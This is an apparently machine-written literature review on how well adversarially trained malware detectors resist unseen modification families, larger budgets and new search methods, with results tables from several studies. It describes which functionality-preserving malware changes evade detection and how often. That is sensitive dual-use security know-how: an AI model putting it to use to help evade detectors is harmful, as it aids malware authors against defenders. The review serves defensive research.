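# Generalization of adversarially trained malware detectors to unseen transformations and adaptive attackers

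## What does generalization mean for a hardened malware detector?

A malware detector is software that decides whether a program is malicious. Older detectors compared each file with a list of known threats. Many now use machine learning to find which properties tend to go with malicious code, based on large collections of labelled files. Attackers respond by modifying their malware until the detector classifies it as benign, while keeping its harmful behaviour intact. Adversarial training is one of the main defences. The defender modifies malware as an attacker would, labels the result as malicious and trains the detector on it. A detector trained this way is called a hardened detector.

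A hardened detector usually resists the attack that supplied its training examples. Generalization is how well it resists anything else an attacker might do, which researchers have often not tested. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) observes that few studies have examined adversarial training as a defence against malware, and that existing evaluations used the same attack strategies to make the training and test samples. Such an evaluation can't show whether the detector has learned to recognise modified malware in general or only the output of one attack. Some recent studies do vary the attack, but they differ in which aspect they change, so "robust to unseen attacks" can mean at least five different things.

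### How a detector reaches a verdict

A static detector inspects a file without running it. It converts the file into numbers, called features, combines them into a single score and flags the file if the score exceeds a threshold. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 3.2 million files, provides a typical example. Its code describes each Windows program with 2,568 numbers, including the file's size, the apparent randomness of its bytes, header fields and details of its digital signature. A model of 500 decision trees turns those numbers into the score. Other detectors don't use hand-designed features. For example, MalConv, a neural network common in this research, reads the file's raw bytes.

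*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gave the field its terms for the two sides of this conversion. The problem space consists of real programs, and the feature space consists of the lists of numbers that a detector computes from them. A function φ, called the feature mapping, converts a program *z* to its features *x*.

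The features record much that doesn't affect what a program does, so attackers can change them without changing its behaviour. For example, a file can contain bytes that never run, and different instructions can do the same job. A change that leaves the behaviour intact is called a functionality-preserving modification, and modifications that work in the same way form a family. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) use three families: appending bytes to the end of the file, replacing instructions with equivalent ones, and moving blocks of code elsewhere in the file. *PhantomCall* (2026) covers a more recent family that alters the function call graph, which is a map of which functions in a program call which others.

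Changing a program's features is much easier than changing the program itself. An attack in feature space adds a perturbation δ to *x* to lower the score, but there may be no working program whose features are exactly *x* + δ. The mapping φ generally has no inverse, so an attacker can't simply derive a program from its features. Editing a program can also change features beyond those the attacker meant to change. To add one call to a system function, for instance, an attacker may have to supply valid parameters and import further components, each of which can alter more features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additional changes side-effect features, η, so the real program's features are *x* + δ + η. The side effects may help or hurt the attacker, and they are usually impossible to compute in advance.

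In their account, an attack on real programs must also meet four constraints. The attacker must be able to carry out the transformations, the malicious behaviour must survive, the result must look plausible to a human analyst, and routine preprocessing, such as removing dead code, must not undo the change.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evasive program can exist only if the attack has a solution in feature space under the constraints that apply there. They also prove that such a program must exist if, in addition, the attacker knows program transformations that produce every permitted feature change exactly. Images meet this second condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but programs generally do not. An attack demonstrated only on feature vectors therefore exposes a weakness in the model but leaves open whether working malware can exploit it.

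How much this matters in practice depends on the features. *PAD* (2023), a study of defences for malware detectors, reports that side effects did not notably weaken attacks in preliminary experiments. The experiments used a refined version of Drebin, a feature set that records which permissions, system calls and network addresses an Android app contains. Whatever the features, defenders have a reason to work in feature space, because generating examples there is much faster. In the malware experiments in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022), an attack on real files took 45.3 seconds per example, against 0.002 seconds for a standard attack on the features. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) nevertheless argues for generating the examples directly in the problem space, since any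 perturbation made in feature space must still be translated back into a program.

### The objective of adversarial training

Adversarial training came to malware from image recognition. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, carried over its central formula, a minimization wrapped around a maximization:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

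Here $x$ stands for the features of a file and $y$ for its correct label, malicious or benign. Training files come from the distribution $D$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. The detector is $f_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$ that training adjusts. The loss $L$ grows as the detector's output departs from the correct label. $\Delta(x)$ is the set of modified versions of $x$ that the defender chooses to consider, and $x'$ is one of them.

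The inner maximization searches for the modified version that the current detector gets most wrong. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to make the average loss on these worst cases as small as possible. In practice, many defenders also train on unmodified files. Lucas and colleagues, for example, minimize a weighted sum of the loss on modified and on original files, commonly with equal weights. Al-Dujaili and colleagues modify only the malware, because developers of benign software have no reason to disguise it.

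Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish several forms of adversarial training, which vary in strength. Adversarial training in the strict sense generates new adversarial examples against the current detector throughout training. Adversarial retraining runs the attack on the training data, adds the results to the original files and trains again. Fine-tuning begins with ordinary training and ends with a phase on adversarial examples alone.

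All of these share two limits, which cause most of the trouble with generalization. The first is that the defender chooses $\Delta(x)$, and nothing in the formula requires $\theta$ to handle anything outside it. The choice also differs between studies. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as every $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) defines it for malware through functionality-preserving modifications and builds its attacks from a fixed stock of code fragments taken from benign apps. Such a stock is a capability set, meaning all the modifications available to an attacker. Two detectors trained to minimize "the worst-case loss" may therefore have been trained against quite different worst cases.

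The other limit comes from the "max", because finding the worst case takes a search that is almost never complete. Al-Dujaili and colleagues describe programs by features that are either present or absent, and let the attacker add features but not remove them. A program that lacks 100 of the features then has 2 to the power of 100 possible variants, about 10 to the power of 30. Training can visit only a few of them, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues call the regions without training examples blind spots.

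The search takes even more computation on real files. Lucas and colleagues calculated that one full pass of training with the instruction-replacing attack would take about 31 years at its original speed of 4,424 seconds per file. They optimized the code, spread the work over more than 140 parallel workers, and capped the code-changing attacks at between 1 and 10 iterations during training, compared with up to 200 at test time.

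A low attack success rate can reflect a weak search, and that weakness can go unnoticed for years. PAD-SMA, a defence for Android detectors that includes adversarial training, had kept the success of 15 attacks below 16.55%, even with no limit on how many features they changed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) then introduced a search designed for binary features, which succeeded against the same defence in 94.56% of cases, again with unlimited changes. Both figures come from feature space, so they do not count working malware.

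### Five tests of generalization

A numerical example shows how the tests differ. Suppose a detector sums the weights of a file's features and flags any file that scores above 0. A malware sample scores 3. The attacker can add four features from family A and four from family B, each of which lowers the score by 1. Either family is enough to evade detection, since 3 − 4 = −1. The defender then trains on family A, which halves the weights of the A-features. The attack with A now leaves a score of 3 − 2 = 1, so the detector catches it.

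The easiest test applies the attack used in training to malware the detector has never seen. A hardened detector can fail even in the toy case, where a different sample that starts at 2 falls to 2 − 2 = 0 under the same four A-features and escapes. The test becomes harder when the new files are also more recent, because malware changes over time. McFadden and colleagues attack their hardened detectors with malware from the two years after the training period.

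A larger budget is a separate matter. The budget limits how much an attack may change, such as how much a file may grow in proportion to its size or how many features the attack may alter. If the attacker is allowed six A-features instead of the four allowed in training, the original sample's score drops to 3 − 3 = 0, even though the kind of modification is the same.

A new family also changes the kind of modification. Family B still works against the detector trained on A, because the features B changes keep their full weight of 1, and the score is again 3 − 4 = −1. This is inevitable in the toy model, where the two families change separate features. Real families may have overlapping effects on a detector's features, so whether protection carries over has to be tested.

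Training on both families does not necessarily protect against an attacker who combines them. Suppose that it halves the B-weights as well. Each family alone now leaves a score of 1, so the detector still catches the file, but using A and B together lowers the score to 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the file evades detection. Training on several families usually means that the inner maximization picks the worst single family for each file, as in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a study of image classifiers. This protects against an attacker who chooses one family per file, but the training includes no files altered by several families at once.

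Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, show that how much an attacker gains by combining two types of perturbation depends on the budget. For a linear classifier and two kinds of bounded noise, they prove that an attacker who must split one budget between the two types does no better than with the stronger type alone. The toy detector, which is also linear, behaves the same way: two A-features and two B-features leave 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which the detector flags. The combined attack succeeded because the attacker could use both budgets in full. The result does not hold for every pair of perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh also prove that noise combined with small rotations and shifts of an image can be stronger than either alone, even under a shared budget. Malware authors often face no shared budget. In the experiments of Lucas and colleagues,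 a cap on file growth restricts code displacement but not instruction replacement, which edits existing bytes.

The remaining test keeps the permitted modifications the same and changes how the attacker searches among them. If the search in training tried only two of the four A-features, only those two would have lost half their weight. An attacker who finds all four would then reach 3 − ½ − ½ − 1 − 1 = 0 and escape, using the same family and budget the defender planned for. Such an attacker may use a new search method. An adaptive attacker goes further and runs or redesigns the attack against the hardened detector itself, which is a much harder test than replaying files that fooled the detector before it was hardened.

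Researchers often change the attacker's search and capability set at the same time, so no one can tell which change defeated the detector. McFadden and colleagues criticise this and test the two separately on Android malware. Detectors trained against a greedy search let through 35.6% of attacked samples under that same search and 62.4% under a learned search with the same code fragments. In another experiment, the defender trained against the learned search with only half of the fragments. That attack then succeeded in 8.7% of cases when limited to the same half and in 91.3% when it had all of them.

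A detector can pass one of these tests and fail the next. This pattern is called robustness overfitting, meaning that robustness holds for the modifications, budget or search used in training but drops outside them. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) use the term for budgets in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* Their detector turns each file into an image, and the attack may shift every pixel value by a small amount. The best defence trained on shifts of up to 2/255 limited the attack's success rate to between 2% and 5% at that size. At 8/255, the attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 9% against a detector trained on the larger shifts. These are changes in feature space and may not correspond to any real program. The similar term "robust overfitting" refers to a different effect, first described for image classifiers, in which robustness on test data declines as training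 continues even though the attack stays the same.

### What the percentages measure

The attack success rate is the share of initially detected malware that evades detection after the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked samples that the detector still classifies correctly. The two need not add up to 100%, because they can have different denominators. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 malware samples before any attack. If 20 of those 80 evade detection after the attack, the attack success rate is 25%. If the tester modifies all 100 samples and the detector still misses the 20 it originally missed, it classifies 60 correctly, so robust accuracy is 60%.

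Both measures depend on the threshold, so testers usually fix the false-positive rate, the share of benign files that the detector wrongly flags, and set the threshold to match. The detection rate is the share of malware the detector catches at that threshold. The EMBER2024 model detects 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, scanning a million harmless files would produce 10,000 false alarms, and Joyce and colleagues point out that many uses require a rate below 0.1%.

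Hardening can shift a detector's scores, so each version needs its own threshold. A low detection rate can also worsen measured robustness. When Lucas and colleagues trained MalConv on attacks that appended bytes totaling up to 5% of file size, its detection rate at 0.1% false positives fell from 96% to 17%. Malware then needed a smaller change in score to fall below the threshold, and the attacks succeeded more often than before the training.

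Attack success rates can also make a detector that catches little malware look more robust than it is, because only the samples it detects most easily are left to attack. Li and colleagues therefore attack only the samples that every detector in the comparison catches at the chosen false-positive rate. This makes the comparison fair, but the shared set can be small (only 54 files in one month), and it holds the malware that is easiest to detect. The success rates they report are therefore probably lower than an attacker would achieve on malware in general.

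The attacker's effort also matters. In their main experiments, McFadden and colleagues count an evasion only if it takes at most 20 queries to the detector, while Lucas and colleagues allow 200 iterations with full access to the model. The attack's success rate before hardening matters just as much. Lucas and colleagues cut the success rate of the code-moving attack from 90% to 5% in their best case. Li and colleagues also report a success rate of about 5% against a hardened detector, for an attack that reroutes function calls, but that attack succeeded only 13% of the time before hardening.

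## Does robustness to one family of modifications carry over to another?

To test whether robustness to one family of modifications carries over to another, researchers train a detector on one attack and then run a different attack against it. Four studies of malware detectors have done this since 2022, and their results range from substantial protection to none.

The studies' results differ partly because their training examples differ. Some examples are working programs, or feature changes that a working program could produce, while others are altered bytes or feature lists that may not correspond to any program that runs. The second kind take less computation to produce, so defenders would save a great deal of computation if training on them also stopped real modified malware.

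### Training and testing on working modifications

The fullest set of results, now a few years old, comes from Lucas and colleagues. They hardened the raw-byte detector MalConv separately against each of their three attacks, then ran all three against every resulting detector. They used 278,316 Windows programs first seen in 2020. At least 40 antivirus products had flagged each malicious file and none had flagged any benign one, so the dataset excludes doubtful cases. The researchers set every detector's threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

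The first attack, displacement, moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. The second replaces instructions with equivalent ones, and the third appends bytes. In all three, the attacker uses full access to the detector to choose changes that make the file look more benign. Displacement and appending may enlarge a file by up to 1%, 3% or 5%, and the success rates below are averages over those limits.

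Lucas and colleagues ran each attack on the same 100 malicious programs, none of which the detector had seen in training. They repeated the attacks five times to reduce the effect of chance. The detectors had completed one full training pass of 55,000 batches. The displacement and replacement rows each show the average for four detectors, trained with between 1 and 10 iterations of the attack.

| Detector trained on | Displacement succeeds | Replacement succeeds | Appending succeeds | Unmodified malware detected |
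|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| Replacement | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Appending (up to 1% of file size) | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| Byte changes that break the program | 67% | 22% | 54% | 86% |

Robustness to one attack can carry over to another without the reverse being true. Training on appended bytes protected against replacement almost as well as training on replacement did, even though appending leaves the existing code alone and replacement edits it. Training on replacement barely helped against the other two attacks, lowering the success of displacement by nine points and leaving that of appending practically unchanged. Training on appended bytes also helped somewhat against displacement, and training on displacement helped somewhat against both of the other attacks.

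With 100 test files, one percentage point is a single file, and repeating the attacks reduces the randomness of the search without adding new malware. The gaps between 84% and 83% and between 15% and 16% are therefore too small to show a real difference. The drop from 84% to 65% is much harder to attribute to chance.

Even the detectors with the better results would remain vulnerable to an attacker who could choose among the three attacks. Appending would succeed 65% of the time against the detector trained on displacement, and displacement would succeed 66% of the time against the detector trained on appended bytes. For every detector trained on a single kind of change, the best of the three attacks succeeds at least 65% of the time, compared with 90% before any hardening.

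Running the attack for more iterations during training improved transfer from displacement training but not from replacement training. When Lucas and colleagues trained on displacement attacks with a single iteration, appending still succeeded 79% of the time and replacement 19%. With ten iterations, those rates fell to 55% and 13%. After replacement training with ten iterations, appending succeeded 89% of the time, slightly more often than against the original detector. Training on more batches did not help either, as displacement attacks succeeded against the replacement-trained detectors 81% of the time after both 10,000 and 55,000 batches.

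Training on random modifications did little to protect the detector, even against attacks from the same family. Lucas and colleagues also displaced code without using the detector to guide the changes. After training on those files, the detector still missed 78% of displacement attacks, 80% of appending attacks and 28% of replacement attacks. Evidently, the training examples also had to be difficult for the current detector to classify.

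Lucas and colleagues repeated the displacement and replacement training on AvastNet, another network that reads raw bytes. All the attacks succeeded more often than on MalConv, possibly because AvastNet reads only 512 KB of a file, so the altered bytes make up a larger share of its input. As with MalConv, training protected mostly against the attack it used, and displacement training helped slightly more than replacement training against appending. The team had no time to train AvastNet on appended bytes, so the evidence that such training protects more broadly comes only from MalConv.

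The appending results also depend on how files are preprocessed. Bostani and colleagues point out that preprocessing may discard bytes added to parts of a file that never run, in which case the attack would fail even against an unhardened detector. But an attacker might respond by disguising which bytes run, as Lucas and colleagues note, so defenders can't ignore the appending results.

### The same two attacks with different features

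On Android, Bostani and colleagues found a pair of attacks for which protection carried over with one set of features but vanished with another. They used about 150,000 apps from 2016 to 2018, a tenth of them malicious, and described each app with two feature sets, the 10,000 most distinctive Drebin features and the 379 RAMDA features. In both sets, each feature is either present or absent. The detectors were a neural network, a linear classifier and a decision tree.

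Their two realistic attacks are PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid. PK-Greedy assumes perfect knowledge of the detector and transplants code from benign apps, choosing pieces with features the detector associates with harmless software. EvadeDroid uses only the detector's verdicts and draws on a different set of code transformations, so switching between the two attacks changes both the modifications and the search.

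Running these attacks in full takes more than 200 seconds per example, which is too slow for training. Bostani and colleagues therefore worked out in advance which features each available transformation changes, and applied those changes directly to the training data. This took about one second per example and used only changes that a real app could undergo.

They then attacked 1,000 malicious apps from the test set. They report the gain in robust accuracy, which is the hardened detector's robust accuracy minus that of the detector without adversarial training under the same attack. In every comparison, they let the attacker change as many features as the training attack could. The figures below are for the neural network.

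| Features | Trained on | Most features changed | Gain against PK-Greedy (points) | Gain against EvadeDroid (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | PK-Greedy | 50 | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| Drebin | EvadeDroid | 80 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Drebin | JSMA | 50 | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| Drebin | PGD | 50 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| RAMDA | PK-Greedy | 90 | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 50 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| RAMDA | JSMA | 50 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
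| RAMDA | PGD | 50 | 47.4 | 59.4 |

With the Drebin features, training on PK-Greedy gave strong protection against PK-Greedy but practically none against EvadeDroid, where the gain was only 0.3 points. The untrained network had much more room to improve against EvadeDroid, since training on JSMA gained 48.4 points against the same attack with the same limit on changes.

In the reverse test with Drebin, training on EvadeDroid gained nothing against PK-Greedy. This result is less informative because the training gained only 17.7 points against EvadeDroid itself, so there was little protection to carry over.

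With RAMDA, the network trained on EvadeDroid resisted both attacks. Training on PK-Greedy carried over in part, as the network gained 31.0 points against EvadeDroid. The other two classifiers show the same contrast between the feature sets. When trained on EvadeDroid, the linear classifier gained 0.5 points against PK-Greedy with Drebin and 31.7 with RAMDA, while the decision tree gained 2.3 and 62.2 points. With RAMDA, all three classifiers trained on EvadeDroid gained more against PK-Greedy than against EvadeDroid itself.

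These comparisons vary the limit on changes as well as the feature set. Fifty changes cover 13% of RAMDA's features but only 0.5% of the Drebin features, so training with RAMDA could explore a far larger share of what an attacker might alter. Bostani and colleagues conclude that compact feature sets make adversarial training more effective. The results are consistent with that, but they come from two feature sets and one collection of apps.

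Single figures for the decision tree also deserve some caution, because a small change of setting can produce a good or bad transfer result by luck. In a related experiment with RAMDA, Bostani and colleagues trained trees on PGD and raised the limit on changes from 50 to 55 and then to 60. Robust accuracy against PK-Greedy fell from 58.1% to 18.8%, then rose to 49.2%. The neural network stayed between 55.7% and 58.6% over the same range.

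### Training on changes that may not match any program

The remaining attacks in the Android table, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), alter only the features. Neither checks that a working app could have the resulting features. PGD repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most increases the detector's error, while keeping the total change within a limit. JSMA also follows the detector's gradients, but here it produced examples that the detector got wrong with less confidence.

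On the Drebin features, the network trained on JSMA did nearly as well against PK-Greedy as the network trained on PK-Greedy itself, and far better against EvadeDroid. In this case, unrealistic training examples protected against a wider range of real modifications than realistic ones did. Ordinary detection did not get worse. The JSMA-trained network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, was 89.0%, compared with 88.9% for the network without adversarial training.

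The ranking reversed for the linear classifier. With Drebin, training on PGD gained 46.1 points against PK-Greedy and 49.0 against EvadeDroid, while training on JSMA gained 0.4 against each. PGD training also lowered the F1 score from 86.1% to 72.6%. With RAMDA, the linear classifier gained more than 70 points against each attack, but its F1 score fell from 71.3% to 51.8%. A classifier that flags more apps of every kind will also catch more modified malware, so some of that gain may not come from recognising modifications.

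Lucas and colleagues tried something similar with raw bytes. They took the bytes that most influenced MalConv's verdict, up to 1% of the file, and changed them to the values that looked most benign, whether or not the program would still run. Training on these modified files reduced the success of three attacks the detector had not trained on, from 90% to 67% for displacement, from 84% to 54% for appending and from 26% to 22% for replacement. Against displacement, the detector did about as well as the one trained on appended bytes.

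But the method lowered detection of unmodified malware from 96% to 86%, the largest loss in the table. Lucas and colleagues suggest that broken programs differ more from ordinary files than working modified programs do, and so distort the training data more. They don't recommend the method over training on the real attacks.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that unrealistic examples did not help at all. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on part of a collection of 17,584 Windows files, half of them malicious. Half of the benign files were packed, meaning compressed or encrypted until run, so that the detector would not treat packing itself as a sign of malware. Each file had 24,222 features, including header fields, imported functions and byte frequencies.

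The attack to defend against was AIMED, which modifies the Windows file itself. It uses an evolutionary search to find variants that the detector misses, and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector's internals. Dyrmishi and colleagues took 1,500 malicious files, altered them with one of four methods and retrained the forest with the altered examples added. The methods were AIMED, PGD and two versions of MoEvA2, an evolutionary search over features. Only one version of MoEvA2 had to respect known rules of the file format.

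| Forest retrained on | Accuracy on unmodified files | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 with format rules | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| MoEvA2 without format rules | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

The test used malware that the detector caught before the attack, which was 1,069 files for the forest without adversarial training. The improvement from PGD was therefore about six files, and both versions of MoEvA2 made the forest slightly worse. Raising the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 changed nothing. Dyrmishi and colleagues infer that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, no amount of additional computation will make them useful.

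Training on the adversarial examples failed even when they satisfied the known format rules, such as the one that ties the number of individual imported functions to the total recorded for the file. All the examples from the restricted version of MoEvA2 satisfied these rules, compared with only 2% from the unrestricted version and none from PGD, but training failed with all three sets. Satisfying the rules does not guarantee that a working program with those features exists.

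The PGD result has another possible cause. PGD needs gradients, which a random forest does not provide, so Dyrmishi and colleagues generated the examples against a separate neural network and then added them to the forest's training data. These examples may not have been difficult for the forest. PGD also made much smaller changes than AIMED did. We can't tell from this experiment whether this low-compute method failed because its changes were unrealistic or because they were small and aimed at the wrong model.

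### PGD and MalGuise: failure in both directions

Only one of the four studies, by Li and colleagues, trained on a feature-space attack and a file-level attack and tested each detector against both. They used AdvDA, an image-based Windows detector designed to adapt as malware changes, with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Their data consisted of malware from March to December 2024 and 16,000 benign files. Each month for five months, they retrained the detector on a fixed set of older files plus 500 recent ones and tested it on malware from the following month.

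Li and colleagues use MalGuise as their file-level attack, which reroutes function calls through added code. The attacker sees only the detector's score and may enlarge the file by up to 5%. Their feature-space attack is PGD on the image, with full access to the detector. They generated fresh PGD examples throughout training, but made the MalGuise examples beforehand by attacking the unhardened detector.

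The table below averages results over the five months and false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. PGD could shift each pixel by up to 2/255 in both training and testing.

| Detector trained on | PGD succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Unmodified malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, older and recent files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| MalGuise, recent files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
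| MalGuise, older and recent files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, which still succeeded every time. Training on PGD gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. Li and colleagues tried six versions of PGD training, combining two sizes of pixel shift with three ways of treating the older files, and MalGuise succeeded against them between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time. They conclude that robustness depends on both the detector and the attack.

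The PGD half of this result may not represent a practical attack. PGD may change every pixel of the image, and since the pixels come from the file's bytes, changing them all would alter the program's code and headers. Lucas and colleagues warn that changing even one byte without accounting for the others would probably make a program useless. Li and colleagues apply PGD to the image and build no program from the result. They chose PGD because existing defences for this type of detector assume it and it allows comparison with MalGuise. No one has shown that malware authors could achieve the 100% success rate with working programs.

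The objection would not apply to an attacker who follows the same gradients but changes only bytes that are safe to change. The appending attack of Lucas and colleagues does roughly this to MalConv, and succeeded 84% of the time. Li and colleagues did not test such an attack on their image-based detector, so it is unknown whether MalGuise training would fail against it.

The other half of the result does concern working malware, since MalGuise produces real programs. But the attack was weak even against the unhardened detector, where its success rate varied from month to month with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. That variation could easily hide a modest benefit from PGD training. When Li and colleagues ran MalGuise against MalConv, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Repeating the transfer test on a detector that vulnerable would give a much clearer answer.

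PGD training was not faster here either. Each monthly update took 0.90 hours, compared with 0.76 hours for training on MalGuise with only recent files, including the time to run the attack. MalGuise training took 18.40 hours when it also attacked the older files. This added less than two points of robustness and made the detector miss more than two thirds of unmodified malware.

### Where the studies disagree

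The attacks' original success rates differ so much that the share of that success removed by training is a fairer measure than the drop in percentage points. In the experiments of Lucas and colleagues, displacement training removed about 40% of the success of replacement attacks and a little over 20% of that of appending attacks. Training on appended bytes removed about a quarter of the success of displacement attacks and nearly 40% of that of replacement attacks. Replacement training removed a tenth of the success of displacement attacks and about 1% of that of appending attacks. Training on the same attack used in testing removed between 60% and 85%.

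By the same measure, PGD training removed about 2% of AIMED's success and none of MalGuise's. The Android results don't allow the same calculation because they are gains over a detector without adversarial training. With RAMDA, training against either PK-Greedy or EvadeDroid also protected against the other, but with Drebin it gave almost no such protection. JSMA training protected the neural network against both attacks with either feature set.

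Results differ most for unrealistic training examples. Training on them gave broad protection to the Android neural network and partial protection to MalConv, but none to the random forest and no measurable protection to the image-based detector. Bostani and colleagues say their results challenge the view that realistic examples are generally better. They also dispute that extra examples are useless, since robustness often improved in their experiments as they modified a larger share of the malware during training.

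The experiments differ too much to show which finding holds in general. Bostani and colleagues kept generating examples throughout training and modified half of the malware, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues added a fixed set of examples once. The platforms, features and attackers also differ. The type of classifier alone could explain much of the disagreement, since JSMA training gained 59.3 points for the Android neural network and 0.4 for the linear classifier on the same apps. None of the studies started with a combination that worked and changed one element at a time until it failed.

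The evidence for training on realistic examples is also limited. AIMED training raised robust accuracy against AIMED to 95.24%, but Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test the retrained forest against another file-level attack, so the result doesn't show whether it resists other working modifications. The Android network trained on PK-Greedy would have looked just as successful if Bostani and colleagues had tested it only against PK-Greedy.

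More encouragingly, McFadden and colleagues recently found that training Android detectors on the varied attacks generated by a learned search also protected them against an attacker absent from training. However, this result is more relevant to robustness against a new search method than against a new family of modifications.

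## What happens when attackers do more, add new modifications or combine them?

An attacker can go beyond what a hardened detector saw in training without using a new family of modifications. They can make larger changes of the same kind, search for longer, or find new modifications that work in the same way. They can also apply several families to one file. Depending on the experiment, the resulting loss of protection ranges from a few percentage points to nearly total.

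### Larger budgets and longer searches

For the raw-byte detector MalConv, training on small changes also protected against larger ones. Lucas and colleagues trained one version on displacement attacks that could enlarge a file by at most 1%, and another on a mix of attacks limited to 1%, 3% and 5%. They then attacked both versions at all three limits. On average, displacement succeeded 20% of the time against the first version and 16% against the second, compared with 90% before adversarial training. Including the larger attacks in training therefore lowered the attack success rate by only about four points, and it slightly reduced ordinary detection, from 95.5% to 95.0%.

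Training on files that grew by up to 1% also protected the detector against appending attacks that could add up to 5%. The average success of those attacks fell from 84% to 30%. But when Lucas and colleagues added the 3% and 5% examples to the training, the detector became worse than it was without hardening. All three of their attacks then succeeded 94% of the time, including instruction replacement, which had originally succeeded 26% of the time.

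This detector caught only 17% of malware even before any attack, so its failure doesn't show that robustness to large appended changes is impossible to learn. Training on larger versions of the byte changes that break the program led to a similar collapse. For raw bytes, then, small training budgets protected better than large ones, partly because they harmed ordinary detection less.

Training with short searches also protected against much longer ones. The test attacks could run for up to 200 iterations, but displacement training with a single iteration per example cut their success rate from 90% to 30%. Caps of three, five and ten iterations reduced it to 16%, 13% and 9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the fastest setting, which took 28 seconds to generate an example, compared with 101 seconds for ten iterations. Replacement attacks succeeded 18% of the time after training with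 one iteration and 7% after training with ten.

The difference between ten and 200 iterations is smaller than it seems, because the first iterations change the detector's score the most. In earlier work on the same attacks, most displacement attacks succeeded in their first iteration, and about a third of the successful replacement attacks needed at most five. A training example made with few iterations therefore already contains much of what a long attack would do.

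Li and colleagues got the opposite result with their image-based detector. They hardened it with three versions of DART, a defence for models that adapt to changing data. All three shift the pixels of recent files during training. DART (clean) leaves older files unmodified, DART (adv) shifts their pixels to make the detector misclassify them, and DART (kl) shifts the pixels to change the detector's output as much as possible, whatever the correct label is. The table shows how often the PGD attack succeeded, averaged over five months and three false-positive rates.

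| Defence | Trained at 2/255, attacked at 2/255 | Trained at 2/255, attacked at 8/255 | Trained at 8/255, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART (clean) | 28.6% | 99.9% | 79.5% |
| DART (adv) | 3.2% | 75.9% | 12.1% |
| DART (kl) | 3.7% | 86.7% | 15.6% |

Li and colleagues base their finding of robustness overfitting on results at a 2% false-positive rate. The larger attack evaded DART (clean) every time and DART (adv) 70% of the time, while the attack with the matching budget evaded DART (adv) 9% of the time.

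DART (clean) is a poor example of the effect of a smaller training budget. Even when its training budget matched the attack's, the attack succeeded 79.5% of the time, so most of the failure came from a weak defence and only about 20 points from the smaller budget. The other two versions show the effect more clearly, as the matching budget lowered the attack's success by more than 60 points. The test attack also took 20 steps instead of the five used in training, but that can't explain the gap, because the detectors trained with the matching budget faced the same 20 steps.

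Training on larger shifts made the detectors worse at catching unmodified malware. Their detection rate fell from 66.6% to 57.5% for DART (adv) and by about nine points for each of the other two versions.

Lucas and colleagues let the attacker use five times the training budget, and Li and colleagues four times, so the size of the increase does not explain why the two studies disagree. A more likely reason is that a larger budget means different things in the two attacks. In an appending attack, the attacker adds more bytes, but each still takes one of the same 256 values as in training. In the PGD attack, every pixel can move further from its original value than in any training example.

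Lucas and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on appended bytes learns to ignore clusters of highly evasive bytes, and it might well ignore longer clusters too. Neither team tested this explanation, and their detectors differ in many other ways. The evidence is more encouraging for working malware, since the displacement and appending attacks produce real programs, unlike the PGD attack on images. But that evidence comes from one detector and budgets of no more than 5%.

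### New modifications of a known kind

Protection carried over much less well when attackers gained new modifications. In McFadden and colleagues' Android experiments, every modification transplants a code fragment from a benign app, and the fragments differ only in what they add. With the Drebin features, the full set contained 3,143 fragments.

McFadden and colleagues use the term "capability drift" for an expansion of the attacker's stock of fragments. To measure its effect, they hardened detectors with half of the fragments and then gave the attacker the other half in steps, each 10% of the full stock. The attacker had full access to the detector throughout.

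| Defender trained against | Learned search succeeds with the defender's half | Learned search succeeds with all fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Learned search | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| Greedy search | 49.5% | 96.1% |

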